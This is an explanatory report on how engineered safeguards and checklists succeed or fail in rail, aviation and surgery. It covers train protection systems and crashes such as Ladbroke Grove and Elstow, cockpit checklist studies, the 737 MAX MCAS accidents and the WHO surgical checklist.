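On 5 October 1999, the driver of a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London acknowledged the warning horn at two caution signals and again at signal SN109, which was red. He kept accelerating into the path of an incoming express at Ladbroke Grove, and the collision killed 31 people, including him. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the driver probably believed he had a signal to proceed. Low sun was shining on the signal's lenses, and equipment over the track partly hid them. He had qualified only 13 days earlier, but inexperience did not fully explain the error, since trains had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

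The horn would have sounded the same at a yellow signal, so hearing it could not correct his belief. No one can now establish whether he pressed the button out of habit, but the recorder data show that a driver can respond correctly to every warning and still drive through a red signal.

At Southall, a few miles further west, the warning had been missing. On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea was running with its AWS switched off because of a fault. The driver passed two caution signals without slowing, braked only when he saw the red, and hit a freight train that was crossing the line. Seven people died. Professor John Uff's inquiry attributed the crash primarily to the driver's inattention, but it also criticised the train company for failing to repair the fault and the rules that let the train run at full speed without the system. When AWS is off, a driver who has come to use the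 horn as a cue to look up no longer gets that cue, and no other sound signals that it is missing. The train also carried a pilot version of a more advanced system that could have braked automatically, but nobody had switched it on.

Uff and Cullen then held a joint inquiry into train protection. They accepted that AWS protection is incomplete, because a driver can cancel the warning and carry on.

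### A brake that the driver cannot cancel

The Train Protection and Warning System applies a train's emergency brakes if the train passes a red signal fitted with the system, whatever the driver does. A pair of radio loops between the rails at the signal triggers the brakes. The loops transmit only when the signal is red.

Stopping a train after it has passed the signal may be too late, so engineers also put a speed trap on the approach. One loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches another loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. With loops 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, for example, the brakes come on if the train is going faster than 20 metres a second (45 mph).

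The braking lasts about a minute, and the driver must then speak to the signaller before moving. The braking is a hard block, like the order limits that a securities trader cannot override at the keyboard. But some drivers have mistaken the stop for an equipment fault, reset the system and driven on without calling anyone.

Regulations made in 1999 required the railway to fit TPWS by the end of 2003, but mainly at signals that protect junctions, which left more than half of all signals without it. The original speed traps could reliably stop a train within the safety margin beyond the signal only at speeds up to about 75 mph, and engineers later added extra loops at some faster sites. A brake command does little if the wheels slide. At Salisbury in 2021, a train with its emergency brakes on slid past a red signal on leaf-covered rails and hit another train.

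### How far the risk fell

TPWS guards against what railway staff call a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. The industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that the risk from SPADs fell by roughly 90% between March 2001 and the end of that decade. The estimate is based on recorded incidents, but it also depends on judgement, because analysts score each incident for how easily it could have led to a collision.

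Over the same years, companies also trained drivers to brake earlier and more cautiously, engineers moved or improved signals that drivers had repeatedly passed at danger, and operators replaced old carriages with trains that braked better and protected passengers better in a crash. Comparing the fall in risk with the fall in SPADs gives a rough idea of what TPWS contributed. SPADs fell by about a quarter, from more than 400 a year to around 300. If the average SPAD had stayed equally dangerous, the risk would have fallen by a quarter too. It fell by 90%, so the average SPAD must have become about seven times less dangerous. A device that mostly acts once a train has gone wrong should have this effect, whereas driver training should mainly reduce the number of mistakes. Better brakes would have reduced both the number of SPADs and the danger of each one, so TPWS cannot account for the whole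 sevenfold drop.

More recent figures show the same pattern. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates the railway, found that SPADs continued to increase in the year to March 2025, while the number of high-risk events remained relatively stable. This is reassuring about the protection, but the railway is relying more often on automatic braking to make up for drivers' mistakes.

In his *Chief Inspector's review* for the following year, Hines is more worried about speed. He calls overspeeding "one of the most significant and insufficiently controlled risks on the railway" and says its causes are well understood but progress has been too slow. He also complains that companies' assurance too often shows that arrangements exist on paper, with limited evidence that staff carry them out. Researchers raise much the same objection to checklists for the AI Act.

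### The collision at Elstow in 2026

In June 2026, a train crashed after passing a red signal that had no automatic braking. According to interim findings from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reported in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*, the train was travelling from Corby to London and passed the signal, south of Bedford, at about 58 mph while still accelerating. It reached about 76 mph before the driver braked, some 10 seconds before it hit a stationary train at around 50 mph. The driver died, and more than 160 people were injured.

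A safeguard that stops a train leaves it safe only as long as the next train also stops. The stationary train had stopped unexpectedly after a fault developed in its AWS and the brakes came on, according to Railnews (2026). Turner (2026), in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning*, adds that the warning had sounded wrongly at a green signal, and that another train of the same type later received a false warning at the same place.

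Turner also writes that the Corby driver acknowledged an automatic warning while the train kept accelerating. If so, the sequence resembles Ladbroke Grove, but the account comes from a brief news report, and RAIB has not yet explained why the train passed the signal.

The drivers' union Aslef told the Morning Star that TPWS on that stretch could have prevented the collision. The recorder data support this. The train lost about 26 mph in its 10 seconds of braking, and at that rate it would have needed some 290 metres to stop from 58 mph. Before braking, it gained 18 mph, which takes at least 240 metres even at one metre per second squared, a faster acceleration than most trains manage at such speeds. It then covered about 280 metres while braking. Emergency braking at the red signal would therefore very probably have stopped the train with room to spare. This assumes that the equipment would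 have worked.

### Positive Train Control in the United States

Positive Train Control checks a train continuously, while TPWS checks it at fixed points. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line and its speed limits, finds the train's position by satellite or trackside equipment, and receives signal and switch settings by radio. From these it calculates how much distance the train needs to slow down or stop. Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described to Congress what happens when a train does not slow for a coming speed restriction. The system alerts the driver, and if the driver does not respond properly, it brakes before the train exceeds the limit.

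PTC covers four dangers: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering sections where people are working, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. It does not protect against a lorry on a level crossing or an overheated wheel bearing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first saw a need for positive train control (PTC) in 1969, when two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut. Congress required PTC on many lines in 2008, weeks after a driver who had been texting ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, causing a crash that killed 25 people. Congress later extended the 2015 deadline twice, to the end of 2020 (Fortune, 2023).

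The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* reports that by January 2021, the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that it believed PTC could have prevented. In these accidents, 305 people died and 6,883 were injured. This averages about three accidents and six deaths a year.

The American total is a different kind of evidence from the British 90%. Investigators looked at each crash afterwards and judged that PTC would have intervened in time. For a train that ran past a red signal, this is a fairly safe judgement, but it assumes that PTC would have been installed there and switched on, with a correct map. The count covers only accidents that the NTSB investigated, so it may leave out smaller ones. It is a good argument for fitting PTC, and the NTSB used it as one for years, but it does not show how many accidents the system has prevented since 2020. To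 find that out, researchers would have to compare accident rates before and after, allowing for changes in traffic and trains.

### How the crew disabled the brakes at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, a steam locomotive fitted with AWS and TPWS was hauling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend. A temporary speed limit of 85 mph was in force near Wootton Bassett junction. RAIB notes that track staff had placed an extra AWS magnet before signal SN43 to warn drivers of the limit.

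The driver did not acknowledge the warning in time, so the system triggered a brake demand. The rule book required him to stop the train and contact the signaller. Rail Technology Magazine's *Wootton Bassett SPAD occurred after driver bypassed brake demand* (2016) reports that he instead told the fireman to open a valve that disconnected AWS from the brakes, and the train carried on. This also made TPWS "ineffective", according to the BBC's *RAIB concludes Wootton Bassett steam train investigation*. The next signal, SN45, was red, but the driver realised too late. The train stopped across the junction, which a high-speed train had crossed shortly before, and nobody was hurt.

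This was a common-cause failure in which the crew manually disabled two safeguards with a single valve. Those safeguards, a warning and an automatic brake, were nominally separate protections in addition to the driver.

The driver had more than 50 years of railway experience, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016). A crew who know about the speed restriction ahead may well see an automatic stop as a nuisance, and bypassing it brings an immediate reward. The regulator banned the operator from the main line in February 2016 over continued safety concerns, and lifted the ban in late March.

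Removing the valve would be a poor solution, because a fault that locks the brakes can strand a train, and the Corby train hit a stranded train at Elstow. Designers can make a bypass slower and more conspicuous, for example by sealing the valve, putting it out of reach of the driving position and recording its use. These measures give the crew more time to think and make a hidden bypass less likely, but none works as well as requiring someone outside the cab to agree before the train moves.

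### Running with faulty protection

The Southall crash led Britain's railway to tighten its rules for known faults. A train with defective AWS should not normally leave the depot. If the equipment fails on the way, the driver must tell the signaller, and the train may continue only as far as the operator's written contingency plan allows. Depending on the fault and the plan, it must run at reduced speed or with a second competent person in the cab.

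American rules for PTC are similar. If a train's PTC equipment fails during a journey, the train may continue, but at first only at restricted speed, or at up to 40 mph where ordinary signals still protect the line. It may go faster once the crew have reported the failure and the dispatcher has kept the track ahead clear for it.

Both sets of rules allow some extra risk to avoid stopping trains in awkward places, and both limit how long that risk lasts. A second person in the cab is probably the weakest of these measures because the two people, like two people watching one screen, are not independent. A lower speed helps even if everyone in the cab misses a signal. But all of these rules work only if somebody knows that the equipment is faulty.

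### The train that the Washington Metro lost

On 22 June 2009, Washington Metro train 112 ran into the back of train 214, which had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112. The fullest account is in the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

The Metro located its trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a coded electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and stop the signal from reaching the receiver, so the control system treats the section as occupied. It then sends the following train a lower speed command, or none, which makes the train stop. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the signal also disappears, and the system keeps trains out of the section even if it is empty, which causes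 delay but no danger.

The designers had relied on the receiver picking up a valid signal only when the section was clear. Near Fort Totten, however, the circuit's electronic modules had begun to oscillate and produce a spurious signal that mimicked the real one, according to NTSB findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum. The receiver therefore registered the track as clear while a train was standing on it. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, because the fault leaves the system less restrictive than it should be.

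In a later letter, the NTSB explains that the system should have sent both trains speed commands that kept them apart. Once the system could no longer detect train 214, it stopped sending that train commands. A train without commands comes to a halt, which is normally safe, but here it left train 214 standing where the system could not detect it. Train 112 kept receiving commands to proceed until impact.

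The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but the investigators found that there was not enough time to stop once the stationary train had come into full view. Complacency alone therefore does not explain the collision. Even an operator who never looked away from the track would have had only those last seconds to react, while the cab display showed a speed that the system had approved.

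The fault had existed for five days, since technicians replaced a component on 17 June and increased the transmitter's power. Operators had not reported anything unusual because reduced speed commands were a normal part of keeping trains apart.

In 2005, near Rosslyn on the same network, operators had braked by hand just in time after a similar loss of detection. Engineers then developed a more thorough test, in which a piece of metal connects the rails as a train's wheels would and staff check whether the circuit registers it. This is a seeded-error test for equipment. The NTSB concluded that the test would have identified the bad circuit before the accident, and named the Metro's failure to use it throughout the system as part of the probable cause, alongside the faulty modules.

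After the crash, the Metro had its operators drive by hand and did not begin to restore automatic driving until December 2024. Driving by hand probably kept operators more attentive, but the speed commands in the cab still came from the track circuits. Modern equipment can have the same problem. RAIB is examining a wrong-side failure of the European Train Control System, which sends drivers their speed limits by radio, near Welshpool in Wales on 15 September 2026.

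## Cockpit checklists and warnings in airliners

Unlike a train, which can stop almost anywhere on its journey, an airliner taking off can stop safely only until it reaches a speed that the crew calculate for each departure. Beyond that speed, too little runway is left, and they must take off even if a warning has just sounded. Airlines therefore try to find wrong settings before the takeoff run starts. In the air, the two pilots supervise an autopilot for most of the flight, and they also supervise each other.

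### Four chances to catch a wrong setting

Flaps and slats are panels on the rear and front edges of the wing that add lift at low speed. If the crew leave them retracted, the aircraft may take off and then stall, which means the wing loses much of its lift. Crews have four chances to avoid this.

The pilots first set the controls from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order known as a flow. They then run a checklist that repeats the most important items. One pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps", the other looks at it and replies with its setting, and the first pilot cross-checks the answer. As a third defence, one pilot on each flight flies while the other, called the monitoring pilot, watches the aircraft's path, its systems and the flying pilot's actions, and speaks up if something is wrong. Finally, a configuration warning sounds if the crew open the throttles with the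 flaps in the wrong position. It is a soft warning, because the engines still deliver full power and the crew have to decide to stop.

Pilots have not memorised most emergency procedures, so one of them reads each step aloud from a checklist before either pilot carries it out. In a few emergencies, the crew do the most urgent steps from memory and check them against the list afterwards.

The law requires airlines to provide cockpit checklists. In the US, section 121.315 of the Federal Aviation Regulations requires each airline to have an approved checking procedure for every aircraft type. The procedure must include everything the crew need to check before starting the engines, taking off and landing, and in emergencies. It must be designed so that the crew don't have to rely on memory, and they must follow it. EU rules require a checklist system that covers all phases of flight and is designed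 according to human-factors principles.

*Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) traces cockpit checklists to 1935, when the prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed because its pilots had not released a lock on the rudder and elevators. Between 1978 and 1990, American investigators still named improper checklist use as a cause or factor in 37 major accidents.

In research published in 1993, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied how airline crews used checklists. They found pilots answering several items at once, leaving lists unfinished after an interruption, skipping the cross-check, and seeing wrongly set controls as correct. They advised airlines to put the most critical items first, before an interruption becomes likely, and to have pilots reply with the actual value instead of "set" or "checked". According to Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*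 (2010), many airlines changed their checklists in response.

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Key Dismukes, a NASA psychologist, and Ben Berman, an airline pilot, wanted to know why these defences still sometimes fail. Berman sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure he saw from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from one to 38. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 monitoring, and 314 other procedures, such as setting up systems or coordinating with air traffic control.

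Only 18% of the deviations were caught and corrected. The rate was 14% for checklist use, 6% for monitoring and about 35% for the other procedures. About a fifth of the corrections came from outside the crew, for example from an air traffic controller, so the pilots caught closer to 14% of all the deviations.

The 14% for checklist use is the share of mistakes in running a checklist that somebody corrected, not the share of all errors that checklists catch. Somebody caught about half of the wrongly set systems, and that figure is a better guide to how well the defences work, because checklists exist largely to find such errors.

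| Deviation | Seen | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of the panel that directs the autopilot | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| System wrongly set | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Flow skipped, checklist used to set the controls | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

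Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots corrected the deviations that were easiest to notice or looked most likely to cause trouble. A wrong autopilot setting soon shows in the aircraft's path, and a controller may query a wrong reply. But when a pilot skips a cross-check, nothing happens if the setting was right. A crew can therefore lose one of their defences without noticing until they make an error that the cross-check would have caught.

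The most frequent omission was a call that the monitoring pilot should make 1,000 feet before the aircraft levels off. Pilots missed it or made it late about a third of the time, often because an automatic chime sounded first. The chime is very reliable, but it depends on somebody having programmed the right altitude, which is one of the things the call should confirm.

Crews also broke the rule on unstable approaches. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or wrongly configured at a set height on its final approach, the pilots must abandon the landing and go around for another attempt. Nine flights were unstable at that height, and only one went around. The other eight became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Air traffic control had given some of these crews a difficult approach. Pressure from an airline to be on time also makes it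 easier for pilots to treat the rule as a formality.

When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations, whereas first officers caught only 12.1% of captains'. First officers may have noticed less, or they may have noticed and kept quiet because correcting a superior several times an hour creates tension. If they kept quiet, better displays would do little to raise their catch rate, and airlines would have to make it easier for them to speak up. Dismukes and Berman suggest requiring specific calls such as "20 knots fast", which may be easier for a junior pilot to say than a general objection.

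### Looking without seeing

On one of the flights, the captain had to confirm that a valve supplying air from a small engine in the tail was on. He looked at the switch and answered "on", but it was off. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), an article on the same flights, calls this "looking without seeing". A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on thousands of flights, and remembers setting it a minute ago, can glance at it and see the position he expects. The memory may even come from an earlier flight the same day.

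Berman recorded 43 cases in which a pilot replied to a checklist item without properly checking it. Some of these lapses were more obvious than the captain's mistake with the switch. For example, another captain answered that the doors were closed while looking down at his flight bag, and the first officer pointed out that a cargo door was open.

This expectation makes the checklist less independent of the flow than it appears, because the pilot who confirms a control's setting has often just set it. In 48 cases, pilots skipped the flow and set the controls as they read the list, which removed the second check. They then missed anything that was in the flow but not on the list. Many people find it hard to check something carefully when they checked it a moment ago, so Berman and Dismukes do not attribute this to laziness. They recommend one pilot's technique of pointing at each item as he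 replied, which slowed him slightly and drew both pilots' eyes to the panel.

One such missed setting led to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on 14 August 2005. Maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure control on manual, and the crew missed the setting in their preflight flow and again in two checklists. During the climb, a horn sounded to warn of low cabin pressure. The same horn also warns of a wrong take-off configuration, and the pilots apparently took it for that. They lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew the aircraft until it ran out of fuel near Athens. All 121 people on board died. On one of Berman's flights, a first officer also forgot to put the pressure system into flight mode, and the crew then missed the mistake in two checklists that covered that setting.

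### How far the figures can be trusted

A deviation is not always an error. If a controller calls just as the 1,000-foot call is due, a pilot may be right to answer the controller first. Berman could also count a deviation as caught only if a pilot spoke up, so a monitoring pilot who saw an omission, judged it harmless and said nothing was recorded as having missed it. Pilots therefore probably noticed more than 18% of the deviations.

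On the other hand, the count omits errors that neither the crew nor Berman noticed, and including them would lower the catch rate. He was often taking notes when the crew were busiest, and he could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads. Nobody can tell which of these effects is larger without planting known errors. The crews also knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful.

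Earlier studies found higher rates of error detection. Observers in an airline audit programme reported that crews caught 36% of errors, and crews in a simulator study detected and managed 63%. Berman recorded trivial lapses that an auditor might ignore and that crews have less reason to correct, so the three percentages do not measure the same thing.

In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the 518 deviations had no visible effect, but 44 put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or setting, that the crew then had to correct. Crews made about three checklist deviations per flight. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, most of which a pilot can get wrong in several ways, so the error rate was probably well below 1% per opportunity. However, crews seldom noticed when they had made a checklist error.

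### The take-off of Spanair flight 5022

Forgetting a task can also cause an accident if nobody notices. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

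On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82 bound for Gran Canaria, taxied out at Madrid and then returned to its stand because an external temperature probe was overheating. The probe's heater, which prevents icing, should work only in flight. A technician disconnected the heater, as the rules allowed, and the crew started again, by now well behind schedule. They never extended the flaps and slats. The aircraft lifted off, stalled within seconds and crashed beside the runway, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

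Spain's accident investigation commission traced the missed checks from the cockpit recording:

- The first officer was running the checklist that follows engine start when the captain told him to ask for permission to taxi. They had not yet reached the flaps, and they did not go back.
- The crew left out a second flap check, which belonged to the take-off briefing.
- In the last checklist before take-off, the first officer read out the correct flap setting, 11 degrees, although the flaps were up. The commission concluded that he had not really checked them.
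- The take-off warning did not sound.

The first three failures were hardly independent, because the same two people made all of them, under the same time pressure, on an aircraft they had already prepared for take-off once that day. The interruption came when they should have set and checked the flaps, so it removed both defences at once. After that, the crew had good reason to believe the flaps were out.

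The warning horn should have sounded anyway, because it does not rely on anyone's attention. A relay on the MD-82 signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. If it wrongly signals that the aircraft is flying, the probe heater comes on at the stand and the take-off warning switches off. One faulty relay could therefore explain both the overheating that delayed the crew and the silent horn. If so, by stopping the overheating, the technician removed the only visible sign that the warning system was not working. The commission could not prove that the relay had failed.

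A test could have revealed the fault. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had advised airlines to test the warning before every flight, but Spanair did not require the test. European regulators made such tests compulsory on these aircraft within months of the Madrid accident.

An invented example shows how much the shared causes matter. Suppose that crews forget the flaps once in 10,000 departures, that two later checks each miss the error one time in ten, and that the warning does not work on one departure in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an aircraft takes off without flaps once in a billion departures, or once in 25 years at 40 million departures a year, which is close to the present world total. If the haste that made the crew forget also makes each later check miss the error half the time, the rate rises to once in 40 million departures, or about once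 a year.

The accident record cannot show which calculation is closer to the truth, because almost any crash after a take-off without flaps will involve a failed warning. The warning system also failed in two such crashes, in Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988. When the horn works, the crew normally stop and the aircraft returns to its stand. American pilots have sent many reports of these aborted take-offs to a confidential reporting system, and they show that the horn has often alerted crews to an error they had missed in their checks.

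### Checklists that sense the switches

Boeing began work on electronic checklists in the 1980s, after its research linked many accidents to errors in procedures. The 777 was its first airliner with an electronic checklist. The list appears on a cockpit screen, with a box around the first unfinished item. For many items, sensors detect the position of a switch, and the item turns green only when the switch is set correctly. Pilots call these closed-loop items. Open-loop items, such as a briefing, have no sensor, so a pilot ticks them off. If the aircraft detects a fault, it adds the relevant emergency checklist to a queue on the screen.

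Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, estimated how many past accidents such a system would have prevented. Two Boeing employees, one of whom trained pilots to use the system and the other of whom was an expert on its design, studied 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001 that might have involved checklist errors. For each one they estimated two probabilities and multiplied them:

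expected accidents prevented = probability that a checklist error occurred × probability that the electronic list would then have prevented the accident.

If they thought it 60% likely that the crew had made a checklist error and 50% likely that the electronic list would then have saved the aircraft, the accident counted as 0.3. The totals were 8.3 accidents for a list without sensors, 15.2 for the 777's version and 19.5 for a version that also alerts the crew when they have not completed the take-off or landing checklist.

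The method is reasonable for a question that no experiment could answer, but the inputs are guesses by people with a stake in the product. Boorman says that they "were not unbiased" and that nobody had verified the estimates experimentally. He also did not compare the electronic list with other uses of the same money, such as more training. The differences between the versions are more informative than the totals, because the same two people made all the estimates with the same biases. They estimated that sensors and automatic selection of emergency checklists almost double the benefit.

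According to Boorman's account of the Detroit crash, the crew skipped the taxi checklist, which included the flaps, and went on to the next one. A 777's screen would have shown them the unfinished taxi checklist instead, with the flaps item incomplete. This works only if the crew turns to the checklist, and Boorman named failing to do so as the one error that the 777's list did not prevent. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA psychologist writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes later cases in which 777s rolled onto the runway with their flaps retracted while the screen still showed the checklist for after engine start. Interruptions had stopped the crews from calling up the next list.

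Boeing dealt with this problem on the 787 by using the aircraft's satellite position to trigger the before-take-off checklist as the aircraft approaches the runway. Barshi expects crews to make other mistakes. Crews sometimes set the flaps correctly for a different take-off from the one they are about to make.

There is little direct evidence that electronic checklists reduce errors. Myers mentions a Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones, but Boeing did not publish it. In a separate experiment, 20 Boeing 747 crew members gave 1.3 times as many correct answers with electronic documents as with paper, in half the time. That experiment tested looking up information and calculating performance, so it is weak evidence of whether pilots notice a wrongly set switch. American guidance still calls for a paper copy on board, partly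 because an electrical failure can blank the screen.

### An experiment with a misleading checklist

An electronic checklist can also mislead a crew who trust it too much. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews in a simulator an engine problem and compared two kinds of electronic checklist with paper, and working from the list with carrying out the steps from memory. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic, whether through an electronic checklist or by acting from memory, discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

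Mosier later described the scenario in more detail in her work with the psychologist Linda Skitka on automation bias. The crews received conflicting signs of an engine fire during take-off. The electronic checklist, which sensed the aircraft's state automatically, recommended shutting down the first engine, but the ordinary engine gauges showed that this engine was recovering and that the second was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The recordings also showed that crews with the electronic checklist discussed less information before deciding.

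The results are in exact quarters, which suggests that the groups were small. If each group had four crews, the result would be three crews against one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With eight crews per group, chance would produce such a gap about one time in eight. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but its direction is more credible because later experiments on automation bias found the same pattern and the recordings suggest a mechanism.

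The experiment and Boorman's analysis are compatible because they concern different tasks. Designers know in advance how a routine item such as the flaps should be set, and can fit a sensor to confirm it. In an engine emergency, the crew have to work out what has failed, and a sensor's reading is only part of the evidence. Pilots who use a list that is very good at routine checks may also come to trust it in an emergency, when they ought to compare it with the gauges.

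Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a more automated emergency checklist, which moves the switches itself once a pilot has started it (*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, 2021). The crew still carries out steps that cannot be undone or that both pilots must confirm. Twelve airline pilots, split into two groups, dealt with an electrical and a hydraulic failure in a simulator. The group with the automated checklist finished 31% sooner for the electrical failure and 42% sooner for the hydraulic one. Workload and awareness of the situation did not change measurably, but the pilots found that the display showed too little of what the automation was doing.

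The speed is unsurprising, as the pilots had fewer steps to carry out. With six pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a loss of awareness. The pilots using the ordinary list were also more experienced, averaging 10,150 flying hours compared with 6,800 for those using the automated one. More importantly, the researchers left complacency and automation bias out of the study. They would need to repeat Mosier and colleagues' test, with a list that is wrong, to find out whether pilots using the automated version still catch its errors.

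Other research adapts guidance to the individual pilot. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), pilots ran a nine-part helicopter preflight checklist in virtual reality while a headset measured their brain activity and a language model gave them guidance. The experimenter helped anyone who got stuck, so the set-up is better suited to studying how guidance affects workload and errors than to testing whether a crew on their own would notice a bad recommendation.

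### The response that Boeing assumed on the 737 MAX

The crews in the engine experiment knew they had an engine problem, but the Boeing 737 MAX depended on pilots recognising a fault in a system that many of them had never heard of. The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, so that the new model would handle like the previous one. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

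Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and correct the stabiliser with their thumb switches. If the movement continued, they would carry out a memorised checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off its electric motor. Federal guidance allowed for a response within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the outcome catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

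*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes what the crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced on 29 October 2018. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and did not stop. Alerts then appeared because the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and airspeeds, and because of a difference in control pressure. The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and then had trouble finding the checklist, which there is no evidence the crew completed.

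When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly enabled MCAS, which began to push the nose down. In other cases of a runaway stabiliser on a 737, pulling back on the column stops the motor. Boeing had disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back. The pilots could not tell which system was moving the stabiliser, so they could not predict whether pulling back would help. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in bursts, pausing after each correction, whereas the checklist described continuous movement.

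The captain did part of what Boeing had assumed. He countered 21 MCAS activations with his thumb switch and kept the aircraft flying. But he never said what he was doing, and neither pilot cut off the motor. When he handed over control, the first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. Barshi and colleagues suggest that fear and the constant shaking impaired the pilots' reasoning. This is plausible but hard to prove from a cockpit recording.

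The previous evening, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut off the motor and completed the flight, so the assumed response was possible. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, should have known about MCAS from the warnings issued after the first crash. They also cut off the motor, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

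Three cases, with one successful response, are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that it was unsafe to rely on prompt recognition. A chemical plant that counts an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard normally has to allow at least 15 minutes for it. Pilots train for much faster responses, such as to an engine failure on take-off, but they practise these for known faults with clear signals. On the MAX, a common-cause failure disabled the pilots as a safeguard when they were needed, because the failed sensor that caused the dangerous movement also produced false alerts that distracted them from it.

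Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. Before the Federal Aviation Administration let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also rewrote the emergency checklists. Pilots had to train in a simulator, whereas before they had needed only a short computer course to move from the older 737. These changes make a quick diagnosis much less important, which is a better remedy than telling pilots to react faster.

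In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that wherever a safety assessment assumes pilots will act immediately and correctly, the manufacturer should consider all the alerts that the same fault could produce. In December 2020, Congress required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps pilots tell which warning matters most. It later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing fits the MAX fleet with a further check on the angle sensors and a way to switch off a false stick-shaker warning.

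## Checklists in operating theatres

Hospitals have produced the strongest controlled evidence on whether checklists make people safer, because complications after surgery are common enough to count. Airline accidents are too rare for anyone to measure whether a checklist prevents them. Surgery is mostly not automated, and the surgical checklist mainly covers what people have done rather than what a machine is doing. The anaesthesia machine is closer to the other cases in this report, because it supplies gas to the patient and often breathes for them while an anaesthetist supervises it. Researchers have tested how well anaesthetists find faults in the machine.

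### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team confirm its 19 items aloud, in three pauses.

At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and consent. They make sure that the surgical site is marked and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also review the patient's allergies, airway and risk of heavy bleeding. At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. They confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the theatre, a nurse confirms that the needle,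 sponge and instrument counts are complete and that specimens are correctly labelled. The team also discuss the patient's recovery.

Some checklist items, such as the sponge count, can expose an error. Others remind the team of a step, such as giving antibiotics, or prompt people who may never have worked together to talk.

### The eight-hospital study

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Trained data collectors followed 3,733 patients before each hospital introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, until discharge or for 30 days. The proportion of patients with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

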